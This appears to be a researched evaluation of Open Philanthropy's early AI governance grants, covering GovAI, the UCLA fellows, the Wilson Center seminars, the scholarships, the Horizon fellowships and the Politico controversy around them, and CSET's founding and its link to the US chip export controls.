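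### Was it too speculative to guide policy?

Nobody in 2018 knew what transformative AI would look like, who would own it or when it would come, so this research's advice about governing it might be guesswork. Open Philanthropy had raised a similar concern about Hanson's work. Its main worry was that his scenario might turn out to have been foreseeably very unlikely, for example because advanced AI differed greatly from other software. But it thought that having many scenarios analysed was valuable and that the risk was worth taking.

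The reply is stronger for a collection of studies than for any single one. If a funder pays for analyses of several futures, one may turn out to be roughly accurate, and comparing them may reveal policies that would help in most of those futures. But Open Philanthropy had only one large scenario study in 2016, so it would have needed others to get this benefit.

Dafoe encountered a related complaint at a machine learning conference in December 2017. In *Governing the AI Revolution*, he called it a misunderstanding to think that people who attend to a risk must believe it is probable, since they need only believe that attention could reduce it. This answers people who think catastrophe is unlikely, but it doesn't address the objection that researchers cannot yet say anything useful about it.

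His agenda contains a better answer to the second critic. He wanted researchers to build explicit models of AI progress and make many short-term predictions that could prove wrong. Accurate models would help with forecasting, and failures would at least give "hard evidence of our ignorance". He also thought many current problems, such as autonomous weapons and AI-assisted propaganda, were milder versions of later ones, so researchers could try solutions while the stakes were low. Leaders of governments and companies were already asking for guidance and would make decisions with or without research.

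These arguments are strongest for work like Ding's, which corrected mistakes about the present that could have led to bad policy however AI developed. They are much weaker for ideal governance, which Dafoe called the least developed cluster and which makes few testable predictions. Dafoe spoke to a subcommittee of the European Parliament, and he, Bostrom and their colleague Miles Brundage advised the British government. This is some evidence that officials found the program's research relevant, though no public account links it to a particular decision.

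### Leaving Oxford

GovAI left Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2021 to become an independent non-profit, and it continued to operate after the institute closed in 2024. Open Philanthropy kept funding it after the move, with $2,537,600 over two years for research and for helping people prepare to enter the field. The money went through the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, rather than the university.

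In February 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended two more grants totaling $2,995,207, according to Longterm Wiki's *GovAI — General Support (February 2025)*, a third-party copy of grant records. That was ten times what it had sent to Yale for Dafoe in 2017. The grants were general support for research on AI governance and for building the community of people who do it.

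## Training people for policy work: fellowships, seminars and scholarships

Few people besides Allan Dafoe were studying the politics of AI when Open Philanthropy began to support him. Field-building was one of Karnofsky's aims in 2016, and from 2017 Open Philanthropy paid for fellowships, seminars, career advice and scholarships to increase the number of people who could work on AI policy.

### Two fellows at UCLA

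In May 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a gift of $1,536,222 to the law school of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). Edward Parson and Richard Re, who taught there, planned to hire two fellows for three years to do research, publish papers and hold workshops on the governance of advanced AI, according to Open Philanthropy's *UCLA School of Law — AI Governance*. The gift comes to about $256,000 a year for each fellow, but it also had to cover the workshops. UCLA School of Law's *The Science of Solid Policy* shows that the posts were full-time academic jobs, so they trained scholars rather than government staff.

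Alicia Solow-Niederman, the first fellow, arrived in 2017, the year she graduated from Harvard Law School, and left in 2019. In 2019 she published an article with Re on AI in the justice system and another, with two different co-authors, on algorithms that assess risk. After clerking for a federal judge for a year, she taught at Harvard and the University of Iowa, and she has been at George Washington University since August 2023. Elana Zeide, whom UCLA also listed as a fellow, is now an assistant professor at the University of Nebraska College of Law. She studies how AI affects privacy, education and economic mobility, according to Silicon Flatirons' *Elana Zeide*.

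Both women stayed in AI law but wrote mostly about systems already in use, whereas Parson had announced an inquiry into transformative AI. Open Philanthropy may not have minded, since it was willing to fund work on immediate problems if it might also help later. In August 2023 OpenAI consulted Solow-Niederman about regulating the most advanced models, which is the kind of later benefit a funder would hope for. But she had managed projects at Harvard's centre for internet research before law school, so she might well have reached a similar position without the fellowship.

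The gift also paid for AI PULSE, a website of short papers. It opened with eight pieces from a 2018 workshop, according to UCLA School of Law's *UCLA Law's PULSE Program Launches Platform for AI Scholarship* (2019). The papers still had some readers in 2025. eScholarship's *The Program on Understanding Law, Science, and Evidence (PULSE)* recorded 579 requests for the most popular one between January and April of that year, and 156 for the next. Those figures don't show whether any policymaker used the papers.

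### Seminars and career advice

In July 2018 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $400,000 over two years to the Wilson Center, a non-partisan policy forum in Washington, to reach people already working in government through a series of in-depth seminars on AI policy. It hoped the seminars would inform decisions in Washington and help identify and empower influential experts. It said that finding such people was a key part of its strategy.

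Good Ventures also stated the aim of raising the salience of AI policy among policymakers in Washington. Karnofsky had been wary of such attention in 2016. A seminar for officials is much less likely to cause alarm than a publicity campaign, but the aim suggests that Open Philanthropy had become less afraid of attention, at least from a well-informed audience.

Open Philanthropy renewed its support several times, and the later grants went increasingly to formal training:

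| Date | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| July 2018 | Seminars, over two years | $400,000 |
| February 2020 | More seminars, over two years | $368,440 |
| June 2020 | Additional seminars | $496,540 |
| April 2021 | Pilot of a training program | $291,214 |
| January 2022 | Training program, over two years | $2,011,251 |

These amounts come from Good Ventures' *Wilson Center — AI Policy Seminar Series (February 2020)* and its pages for the other grants. They total about $3.6 million, but only the first $400,000 dates from before 2020. The last grant funded training for congressional staff and other policymakers. Its ultimate goal, according to Good Ventures' *Wilson Center — AI Policy Training Program (2022)*, was better access to technical expertise. The Wilson Center's *Artificial Intelligence Lab* describes two series, one for mid- to senior-level congressional staff and one for their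 counterparts in the executive branch.

A seminar has an advantage over a fellowship because its students already have jobs in which they can use what they learn. But a seminar can't make them specialists, and those who change jobs may move to one where the knowledge isn't useful.

Open Philanthropy also supported 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. Muehlhauser's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* lists the 2018, 2019 and 2020 grants to 80,000 Hours as governance funding, but he estimated that less than 35% of each grant supported governance. He called such estimates "just guesses".

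80,000 Hours published guides to AI policy careers, including one specifically about the United States. Muehlhauser recommended them in 2021, though he didn't endorse everything in them. He wished similar guides existed for jobs outside American and European governments and think tanks. Written advice can reach many people cheaply, but its effects are very hard to trace, because a reader who joins a government department years later may never tell anyone what prompted the choice.

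### The scholarships and the technical fellowship

In March 2020 Open Philanthropy awarded scholarships to people who wanted to pursue or explore careers in AI policy. It recommended $594,240 in total, and recipients returned $700 that September, according to Good Ventures' *Study and Training Related to AI Policy Careers — Scholarship Support*. The money was flexible and not limited to tuition for a particular degree.

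Open Philanthropy made the awards just after the period 2016 to 2019, but probably planned them during it. *Study and Training Related to AI Policy Careers — Scholarship Support* links to the call for applications without giving its date. Since staff had to collect and judge the applications before March, the call most likely went out in 2019. In 2025 the page still carried a promise of an update once the full list of recipients was known, but it did not include their names or number. Outsiders therefore cannot work out the cost per person or check who went into policy.

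The Open Phil AI Fellowship, which people often confuse with these scholarships, trained technical researchers. Its first class, in May 2018, had seven doctoral students in machine learning, chosen from more than 180 applicants. Together they were to receive about $1,245,000 over five years, or roughly $36,000 a year each, according to Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class*. One of them, Noam Brown, had created the first program to beat top humans at no-limit poker. Another, Aditi Raghunathan, worked on making machine learning provably reliable.

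The fellows' broad mandate to think about AI's long-term effects may explain part of the confusion, and the programs' names add to it. Open Philanthropy also supported two AI researchers in 2018 with about $159,000 through its "AI Scholarships", and Longterm Wiki's *AI Scholarships — Scholarship Support (2018)* shows that these were meant to expand technical safety research. Muehlhauser's list of governance grants includes the 2020 policy scholarships but neither of the technical programs. The UCLA gift and the first Wilson Center grant total about $1.9 million, and mistakenly counting the first class of technical fellows would inflate that by almost two-thirds.

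### Why train people before choosing a policy?

Muehlhauser's explanation starts from uncertainty about whether an intervention would do good or harm. He wrote in 2020 that stricter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the risk of a catastrophe, or might favour AI development in countries with lower safety standards. He used an example to show why possible harm matters more than ordinary failure. A $1 million grant with a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit, and otherwise no effect, has an expected value of 40 units. If it also has a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, its expected value falls to 20 units.

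Training people lets a funder postpone choosing which policies to support. In a forum post, *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, Muehlhauser (posting as lukeprog, 2021) advised people who cared about AI's long-term risks to spend years gaining experience and credibility, so they could act once it was clearer what to do. He thought the most important decisions might fall within an "AI crunch time" of one to 20 years, which would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060 if it came before 2100.

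He gave these reasons after most of the early grants, so they may be more orderly than the thinking at the time. But they fit Karnofsky's 2016 argument that early grants would at least leave more people informed about the risks.

The argument for training advisers depends on how many stay in the field and how good their judgment is, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a law would do 100 units of good in half of all plausible futures and 100 units of harm in the other half. Campaigning for it now has an expected value of zero. An adviser who waits until the situation is clearer, and then takes the right side three times out of four, has an expected value of 0.75 × 100 − 0.25 × 100 = 50 units. If a third of such advisers leave the field first, the average per trainee falls to about 33 units. But if those who stay are right only half the time, it falls to zero, and if they are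 right less often than that, training them does harm.

Part of the money is wasted when trainees leave the field, but bad judgement among trainees can make the whole program harmful. A funder can count how many trainees still work in policy but can hardly test in advance how well they will judge an unprecedented crisis. Muehlhauser's dates make the problem worse, because someone who won a scholarship in 2020 might have to wait 40 years before the skills mattered most, and by then might have retired or forgotten much of what they learned.

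It is equally hard to tell what the training changed. Open Philanthropy chose people who already wanted to work on AI policy, and some of them would have entered the field another way. A fair test would compare recipients with similar applicants who narrowly missed out, but Open Philanthropy has published no such comparison for the UCLA fellows or the scholars.

A reader of the 2021 post, weeatquince, questioned whether policy goals were so hard to choose. Muehlhauser had spent hundreds of hours discussing them with experienced colleagues and found very little agreement. weeatquince replied that hardly anyone had tried ordinary planning methods, such as listing possible goals and testing them against different futures, and that researchers at several institutes had said this work was not happening. If weeatquince was right, Open Philanthropy could have learned more about what to aim for while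 it trained people. But Muehlhauser said there were too few suitable researchers, so the two activities competed for staff.

### From a policy fellowship to the Horizon Institute

By July 2021 Open Philanthropy was inviting applications for a new Technology Policy Fellowship, which placed people in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks around Washington. The organisers wanted it to suit applicants who knew little about how policy was made. Open Philanthropy supported 15 people in the first class, some in AI policy and some in biosecurity. It told applicants that fellows in Congress could expect to research policy, draft legislation and teach members and colleagues about technology.

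The 2022 cohort cost $2,869,940, including grants to some of the host organisations, according to Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)*. That is about $191,000 for each of the 15 fellows. The program soon passed to a new non-profit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Remco Zwetsloot co-founded and directed. Horizon's placements last one or two years, according to a profile in the Chronicle of Philanthropy.

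The Horizon fellowships were a much more direct route to government than the UCLA fellowships, because Horizon fellows could help write legislation, while UCLA fellows wrote articles that officials might not read. That direct involvement also made the Horizon fellowships much more controversial.

### Politico's criticism

In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* focused mainly on Horizon. It reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen fellows, and that three senators leading work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Critics feared that the fellows would steer Congress towards distant catastrophes and away from bias, misinformation and privacy. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, also thought the network might promote licences for advanced AI, which would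 protect leading companies from competitors.

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest. Open Philanthropy had funded OpenAI, Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Muehlhauser sat on Anthropic's board. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had long chaired the board of Congress's ethics office, thought paying through Horizon looked like an attempt to hide where the fellows came from.

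Zwetsloot replied that Horizon pursued no particular policy, did not select fellows for their beliefs about long-term risk and did not direct them to particular offices. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, said that the organization had taken no active part in choosing, training or placing them. He denied that money motivated the work, and argued that rules for the most advanced models would burden rich companies and give smaller ones an advantage. Moskovitz promised to put any return from Anthropic into philanthropy. Senate offices said that senators made their own decisions and senior staff supervised the fellows. Zwetsloot and Levine pointed out that other groups placed technology fellows in Congress. Federal law allows non-profits to pay such fellows' salaries.

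The replies answer some complaints better than others. Politico found a document from 2022 in which Open Philanthropy said it would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy also said there that it welcomed ideological diversity and required no particular worldview, so the document doesn't prove that anyone screened candidates by belief, but it may have influenced who applied. Levine would not say how much Open Philanthropy had spent on Horizon's fellows since the first grant, and Zwetsloot did not answer a question about its share of Horizon's budget. Fortune (2023) went too far in describing the funder as "covertly" wielding influence, because Open Philanthropy had published the names and placements of the first class, but the lack of answers about later funding gave critics reason for suspicion.

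Politico showed that the fellows had access to lawmakers, but found little evidence that they had changed any policy. Senator Richard Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow had worked on his licensing plan. The clearest case of lobbying for licences involved Jeff Alstott, a researcher at the think tank RAND Corporation. He told contacts he had shared a proposal with about 40 congressional staff. Open Philanthropy funded RAND too, but Alstott was not a Horizon fellow, and RAND denied that any funder could influence its conclusions.

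Most of what the article criticised began after 2019:

| Subject of the criticism | Date |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI | 2017 |
| Founding grant for Georgetown's think tank | 2019 |
| Grant for the work of Paul Scharre, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security | 2020 |
| Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic | 2021 |
| Horizon's first fellows | 2022 |
| $15.5 million for RAND's work on AI and biosecurity | 2023 |

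The complaint does not involve the UCLA fellows or the Wilson Center seminars. Concern about donors paying congressional staff does not apply to either program, because UCLA employed its fellows and the government staff who attended the seminars kept their own jobs. Raji's broader worry does apply, because both programs let a private funder help decide which AI problems received attention. Training staff at the Georgetown think tank raised a similar concern.

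### Where later fellows went

Horizon has grown quickly. It had more than 85 fellows and alumni in mid-2025, according to the notice for the *2026 Horizon Fellowship*. Horizon's own review of 2025, quoted in Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service — Fellows Placed*, gives a larger figure of over 150 people moved into technology policy in three years. The larger figure may include people Horizon helped outside the fellowship.

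An earlier evaluation, Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, was very favourable. It reported that everyone who had finished the fellowship was still in policy or public service. Horizon had placed just over 50 people at the time. Founders Pledge recommends Horizon to donors, and its evaluation relied partly on interviews with Horizon fellows. It also acknowledged that it was too early to judge the effect on careers.

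The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, written after August 2025, was more critical. It reported nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, which is some evidence that the program was not partisan. It also described two fellows who had worked on export controls for advanced chips, a policy many effective altruists support. One was at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the other at the agency that administers the controls, and both received offers to stay in government. Horizon said that host organisations decided what fellows worked on, but Horizon still has some influence because it chooses and trains the fellows available to them.

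The Washington Examiner also reported some of the information about Horizon's finances that Politico had found missing. Good Ventures gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, about four times the cost of the first cohort. The Examiner did not connect any fellow to a law. It raised a possible connection to a chip export bill introduced by Senator Jim Banks, who had hosted a fellow, but his office did not respond.

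TechCongress, a separate program, had placed 140 technology specialists in Congress by early 2026. Its founder, Travis Moore, told Roll Call that two-thirds of its graduates moved into public service or non-profits (*Trading startups for statutes*, 2026). One of them, Victoria Houed, went from the House Speaker's office to AI policy at the Commerce Department, and in 2025 helped start a non-profit. Moore's figure includes non-profits of every kind, so the share still working on technology policy may be lower. TechCongress has been running for much longer than Horizon, so two-thirds is probably a better guide than Horizon's early perfect record to how many fellows a funder can expect to keep.

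## Founding a think tank: the Center for Security and Emerging Technology

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended $55 million for a new think tank at Georgetown University, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which would advise the American government on AI. CSET was meant to be more permanent than fellowships and seminars, which prepare officials a few at a time. Part of the reasoning came from Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy whose work Open Philanthropy had supported since 2017.

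### Richard Danzig's warning to the military

Danzig had drafted a manuscript on the risks of advanced technology in biology, computer networks and AI. In August 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a $260,000 grant to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington defence policy think tank. The grant was for Danzig to revise and publish the manuscript, host a workshop, and give about four speeches to military and intelligence officials. According to Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security — Technological Risks and National Security*, staff broadly agreed with his concerns and thought his experience made him particularly well suited to raise them with national security officials. Helen Toner, who later helped found CSET, investigated the grant.

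The manuscript became CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018). Danzig accepted that the American military had strong reasons to seek technological superiority over every potential adversary, but he argued that superiority is not the same as security. A stronger military deters attacks but cannot deter accidents, because nobody chooses to have one. New technology also spreads soon after its invention, often to countries with lower safety standards and smaller safety budgets. As more armed forces use complex systems that few people understand, the systems interact in more ways. Danzig therefore expected progress towards superiority to increase the risk of losing control.

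He was worried about accidents, emergent effects and sabotage. One such accident happened in 2017, when the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker near Singapore. Nobody had attacked the ship, and more firepower would not have saved it. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, uses the ship's navigation software to illustrate the stakes, because a collision at sea could be one of the most likely triggers of a war between the United States and China.

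An emergent effect is a property of a whole system that isn't found in any one of its parts. Danzig's example was the First World War. Before 1914 the great powers planned to mobilise their armies as fast as possible, relying on railway timetables. In July 1914 Russia considered mobilising against Austria alone, which might have raised the pressure on Austria without giving Germany an excuse to join in. As The New York Review of Books recounts, the general in charge of mobilisation was horrified, because a partial call-up would raise too few troops to fight Austria and would wreck the plan for a full one. The Czar therefore ordered full mobilisation. Each country's timetable made sense by itself, but together they left very little room for a limited response.

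Danzig had little faith in the usual remedy of keeping "humans in the loop", meaning that a person must approve what a machine does. He wanted the military to plan for failures and design systems that recover from them. He also wanted it to work with its opponents on reporting systems, shared controls, contingency plans and treaties, because a virus or an AI system that another country released by accident could do as much harm in America as in that country.

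Danzig's argument shows that superiority isn't enough, but not that a smaller lead would be safer. If the United States slowed down and a less careful country overtook it, accidents might become more common. He admitted that nobody could reliably estimate these risks. An official could therefore agree with everything he wrote and still want the largest possible lead, along with better safety engineering.

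The report reached its intended audience. Officials from the research agencies of the intelligence community and the Defense Department sat on the panel when CNAS launched it in June 2018. That September Open Philanthropy added $400,352 for more outreach, according to its *Center for a New American Security — Outreach on Technological Risk*. Danzig planned to keep talking to American officials and to take the argument to national security leaders abroad. He also presented it in Oxford, as described in the University of Oxford's *Technology Roulette*. None of this shows that anyone in the military changed a plan because of him, and one retired official giving speeches could have only limited influence.

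### Why a new center, and why Matheny

Luke Muehlhauser investigated the CSET grant and announced it on 28 February 2019 in a single paragraph, *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank* (Muehlhauser 2019). *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, which CSET's staff reviewed before publication, gives Open Philanthropy's reasons for the grant.

The $55 million was to last five years, or $11 million a year, only slightly more than the $10 million a year that OpenAI was receiving. The grant was larger mainly because it was longer. Open Philanthropy gave the same explanation, saying that a new center needs a long commitment to get started. The grant was by far the largest for governance in the period.

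Open Philanthropy did not explain why it founded a new think tank instead of expanding CNAS or another existing one, which would presumably have been quicker. A likely reason is that an established think tank has its own leaders, donors and habits. A new one could try a different way of working, which Toner has said was a founding goal. In *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET* (2025), an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on Chinese technology, she described a data science team whose work underpins the center's analysis and said the founders had hoped other think tanks would follow.

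Open Philanthropy also gave no reason for choosing Georgetown. The university is in Washington and has a well-known School of Foreign Service, where one of CSET's first fellows was already teaching. CSET meant to prepare students, faculty and its own staff for policy jobs, and a university is a natural place to do that. A new group with one very large donor may also have looked more independent inside a university than on its own.

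The choice of Jason Matheny is much better documented. He had been director of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, and he sat on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018. He had also worked in global health for years and co-founded New Harvest, a non-profit that supports research on producing meat without animals. Open Philanthropy thought he was unusually attentive to the risks of new technology and broadly shared its interest in doing as much good as possible for the money. It believed he combined these qualities with government experience "to a unique degree". Leaders in defence, intelligence and policymaking had told staff that he was respected and well informed, but these reference checks were confidential, so readers cannot verify them.

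The founding team included these people:

| Person | Role at CSET | Earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | Director | Director of IARPA |
| Dewey Murdick | Data science | Department of Homeland Security, IARPA, Chan Zuckerberg Initiative |
| William Hannas | Lead analyst | Analysis of Chinese science and technology at the CIA |
| Helen Toner | Strategy and plans | Open Philanthropy, then research on Chinese AI in Beijing |
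| Tessa Baker | Operations | Business research, consulting for government |
| Ben Buchanan | Faculty fellow | Cybersecurity research at Georgetown |
| Jamie Baker | Distinguished fellow | National Security Council, chief judge of the military appeals court |
| Michael Sulmeyer | Senior fellow | Cyber policy at the Pentagon and Harvard |

Five of the eight had worked for the government on defence, intelligence or homeland security. Toner was the only one who had come from a job in AI strategy. That job was at Open Philanthropy, which was now funding the center and disclosed her former post. The grant page lists no other personal ties, but Open Philanthropy had stopped writing about such ties in August 2017, so readers can't tell from the page whether there were any.

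### Testing the case for the grant

The case for funding the center rested on four premises: governments would face growing demands to act on AI, the details of what they did could matter greatly, good advice was scarce, and the center's team could provide it.

Open Philanthropy expected demands for action to become more frequent if AI kept progressing quickly, and they did. Saif Khan, who studied the semiconductor industry at CSET, recalled in ChinaTalk's *The Case for DUV Controls* that in those days hardly anybody cared about AI policy or even chip policy, and researchers had "all the time in the world" to think ahead. By 2026, he said, something new happened every day.

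The second premise also looks right, as American limits on chip sales to China illustrate. In October 2022 the government barred sales of Nvidia's best AI chips, the A100 and H100. Nvidia then designed modified versions for the Chinese market that fell just within the rules, and the government banned those a year later, according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025). Buchanan, who had left CSET to work on the rules at the White House, said in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* that in hindsight he would have used the 2023 measure, performance density, from the start. One technical choice therefore let China legally buy powerful chips for about another year. But Open Philanthropy had also written that the important details were hard to foresee. Buchanan's group knew as much about AI chips as anyone in government and still chose the wrong measure, so there was a limit to how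 much even expert advice could help.

Jordan Schneider, who hosts ChinaTalk, remembered telling Khan in 2023 that three people were watching Chinese AI, and by 2026 he put the number of full-time specialists serving English-speaking policymakers at thirty or fifty. These offhand figures suggest that knowledge was scarce when CSET opened. Open Philanthropy also complained that national security officials often cared too much about technological superiority and too little about accidents and emergent effects. The only authority it cited for this was *Technology Roulette*, which it had paid Danzig to finish. Danzig knew the Pentagon well and had drafted his argument before he got the money, but Open Philanthropy had picked him because it agreed with him.

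The two shortages need different experts, which complicates the fourth premise. The founding team was very well qualified to explain China's technology to American officials, but less obviously suited to persuading them that pursuing superiority could be dangerous. Open Philanthropy listed three goals for CSET: assess technology worldwide, particularly in countries that interested American policymakers; write reports and briefings with practical options; and train people for policy jobs. It did not mention accidents or emergent effects in any of these goals.

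Open Philanthropy's case for the grant also assumed, without saying so, that officials would use better information to make AI safer, when they could equally use it to compete harder. The grant page describes a policymaking system that "internalizes concern" over accidents and emergent risks, but doesn't explain how reports on foreign technology would produce such a system.

### Did the advice come too early?

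Open Philanthropy listed several ways the grant could go wrong. The first was that it could "easily" be premature, because advanced AI was so poorly understood. CSET mostly avoided this problem by studying things that already existed, which didn't require a theory of transformative AI. According to *Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, an encyclopedia article, CSET published reports in September 2019 on how immigration policy affected the American AI sector and on China's access to foreign AI technology.

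CSET's study of Chinese military purchasing is the best example of the method, because it provided useful evidence on a question that officials were already asking. Its researchers reviewed 21,088 procurement contracts that the Chinese military had published from April to November 2020. CSET reported that the military relied on American technology and on factories in Taiwan and South Korea for its AI chips. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, later used the contracts to argue for chip controls in *Blocking China's Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security*.

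CSET also did some timely work on risks from AI itself. In January 2023, about two months after ChatGPT's public release, it published a study with OpenAI and the Stanford Internet Observatory on how propagandists might use language models to automate the writing of misleading text.

According to the encyclopedia article, Chinese officials announced in May 2023 that they would restrict foreign access to some public information, partly because of studies by think tanks such as CSET. This is fairly good evidence that CSET had found information worth hiding, but the restrictions also make similar research harder.

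Open Philanthropy had also warned that a new organisation would face unforeseen problems, and one arose from a report on Chinese biotechnology. Its author, Anna Puglisi, told a congressional committee in September 2024 that the Chinese company BGI had threatened to sue her for libel. Georgetown had at first refused to cover her legal costs if BGI sued. After her testimony, the university said it stood fully behind the report and was prepared to defend it and its authors.

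### The link to the chip controls

Open Philanthropy's second worry, which Karnofsky had raised in 2016, was that attention to AI could bring premature regulation. Staff thought CSET would be careful about this. The largest policy that anyone has traced to CSET is the export controls of 7 October 2022, which restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment.

At CSET, Buchanan, Khan and Tarun Chhabra co-wrote reports urging America and its allies to tighten control of chips and chipmaking equipment. *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan 2021), published in January, included a section on the security benefits of China's dependence on foreign chips. All three joined the Biden administration that year, as did Matheny. The Wire China, whose reporters interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials, found that the incoming staff had orders to start work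 on equipment controls as early as the presidential transition. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, backed them. They added AI chips to the plan, along with a rule that applied to foreign factories using American technology. Several former officials described Chhabra as a key architect of the plan.

Buchanan gave a matching account. He said a small group, including Chhabra, Khan, Chris McGuire, Teddy Collins and himself, arrived in 2021 convinced that computing power was central to AI, and spent two years putting the controls in place. Khan thinks the years at CSET mattered because National Security Council officials spend their days on emergencies and have no time to develop a policy from scratch, while his group already had ideas "on the shelf" when the chance came. Both men are proud of what they did and have some reason to emphasise their own part, but The Wire China's sources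 support their account.

There were many other causes. In 2019 the first Trump administration restricted sales to the Chinese company Huawei. In 2020 it extended the restrictions to goods made abroad with American technology, and it also pressed the Netherlands to limit sales of advanced chipmaking machines. McGuire came from the national commission on AI, which recommended export controls in its 2021 report. Allen called CSET and the commission the two most influential institutions outside government on these questions, but they overlapped, since Matheny belonged to both. Officials also hurried because Nvidia was about to start full production of the H100, and because China had fired missiles into the waters around Taiwan after Nancy Pelosi's visit in August 2022.

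The United States would probably have restricted China's chip industry in some way without CSET. The decision to also cut off China's access to AI chips, almost eight weeks before ChatGPT came out, is harder to imagine without people who already believed that computing power would decide who led in AI. That belief came partly from others' research. Buchanan credits technical results from 2018 to 2020, above all a paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues on how AI improves as developers use more computing power.

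How much Open Philanthropy's money mattered is even less certain. Buchanan already taught at Georgetown and might have written the same things without the grant. But the grant gave him colleagues who knew the chip industry in detail and a director with friends in government, and all of them were ready when a new administration was hiring.

The controls could count as the premature regulation that Open Philanthropy feared, depending on the definition. They did not tell American laboratories how to build or test AI, which was the kind of rule Karnofsky had worried about, but they were certainly heavy government involvement, which the grant page also warned against. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that favours looser limits, thinks they did real damage. Its *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (2025) calls the policy largely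 a failure from the first day and argues that America should deny AI technology to the Chinese military without giving up the whole Chinese market. Phenomenal World (2025) reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made a related argument to President Trump that America is better off if China depends on American chips than if it has none of them.

The controls' defenders mostly gave reasons that do not involve transformative AI. In The Wire China's *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work*, Estevez, who oversaw the controls at the Commerce Department, cited AI's role in future military operations. Buchanan's group had justified them by pointing to nuclear weapons and codebreaking. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary responsible for the rules, was less enthusiastic and said in December 2024 that trying to hold China back was "a fool's errand".

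Neither side has shown what China would have built with unrestricted access, so it is still disputed whether the controls did harm or good. Their effect became harder to measure in 2025, when the US government started to undo them. It withdrew a worldwide rule on chip sales in May. By August it had allowed Nvidia to sell China a weaker chip, the H20, in return for 15% of the revenue, and it later approved the stronger H200. McGuire called the H200 decision a "sea change" in CFR's *Media Briefing*. The White House had also closed the National Security Council office that did much to design the controls. CSET's influence had come largely through a few people in government, and it weakened after they left and their office closed.

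### After Matheny

Open Philanthropy's third worry was its dependence on Matheny. It wrote that it would have to reconsider its support for CSET if he left, which he did within about two years.

In January 2021 Open Philanthropy recommended another $8 million for CSET. Good Ventures described this as an addition to the original grant, particularly for work on AI and security, and still named Matheny as CSET's leader. In August 2021, when Matheny was working for Biden, Open Philanthropy recommended a further $38.92 million over three years, bringing its total support for CSET to $101.92 million. The last grant averaged about $13 million a year, up from $11 million for the first.

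The worry could still have been reasonable. By the time Matheny left, the rest of the center's leadership was established, and his successor, Murdick, had been there from the start. A departure in the first six months might have been much more damaging. Matheny's move is also hard to count simply as a loss, because CSET's purpose included preparing people for government, and he took several of its ideas with him.

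He became chief executive of RAND in 2022. As evidence that other think tanks had copied CSET's model, Toner cited RAND's large effort on emerging technology and the translations and data graphics at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). RAND is weak evidence of imitation because CSET's founder ran it and the same funder supported it, so CSIS is the better example.

### Did CSET feed the rivalry it was meant to temper?

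The most serious objection to CSET is that it pushed US policy in a harmful direction. Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024) argues that think tanks close to effective altruism, including CSET, used their access to the White House to present AI as a new arms race and promote a hostile policy towards China. It also claims that the 2022 controls bore every sign of careful direction by CSET. That claim goes too far, because Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and the National Security Council all had a part in the policy, and Biden told his staff to keep the controls narrow. But the objection requires only that former CSET staff helped design the controls, which is documented.

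Open Philanthropy had itself named arms-race dynamics and "use it or lose it" first strikes among the most important risks of advanced AI, and said that a single-minded pursuit of superiority could make them much worse. In September 2022 Sullivan announced that a lead of a couple of generations in technologies such as chips was no longer enough, and that America "must maintain as large of a lead as possible". Buchanan says his own view was "always maximalist". After the controls took effect, China restricted exports of a growing list of critical minerals.

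Competition can be dangerous even if nobody wants a war. Foreign Policy (2018) compared automated weapons to trading programs, which have sent share prices tumbling within minutes. Stock exchanges can halt trading when that happens, but battlefields have no such mechanism. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) denies that countries were in an AI arms race, but warns that the perception of one could lead them to cut corners on testing and deploy unsafe systems.

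The best reply is that America and China were already rivals and would have stayed so. The Trump administration acted against Huawei in the year CSET opened, before the center could have influenced anything. Officials were going to make decisions about Chinese AI with whatever information they had, and they would hardly have listened to outsiders who refused to discuss competition. On this view, Open Philanthropy was right to fund people whom the national security community trusted, because only they could persuade its members to take accidents seriously. A larger American lead might even help by giving the country's developers time to be careful, though Allan Dafoe had treated that as an open question.

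Open Philanthropy also supported direct contact between rivals. Its *Center for a New American Security — Risks from Militarized AI* describes $101,187, less than 0.2% of CSET's founding grant, for a working group of experts from the United States, Russia, China and Europe. They were to look for confidence-building measures, which are steps that reduce the chance of miscalculation between states. Danzig had recommended this kind of cooperation.

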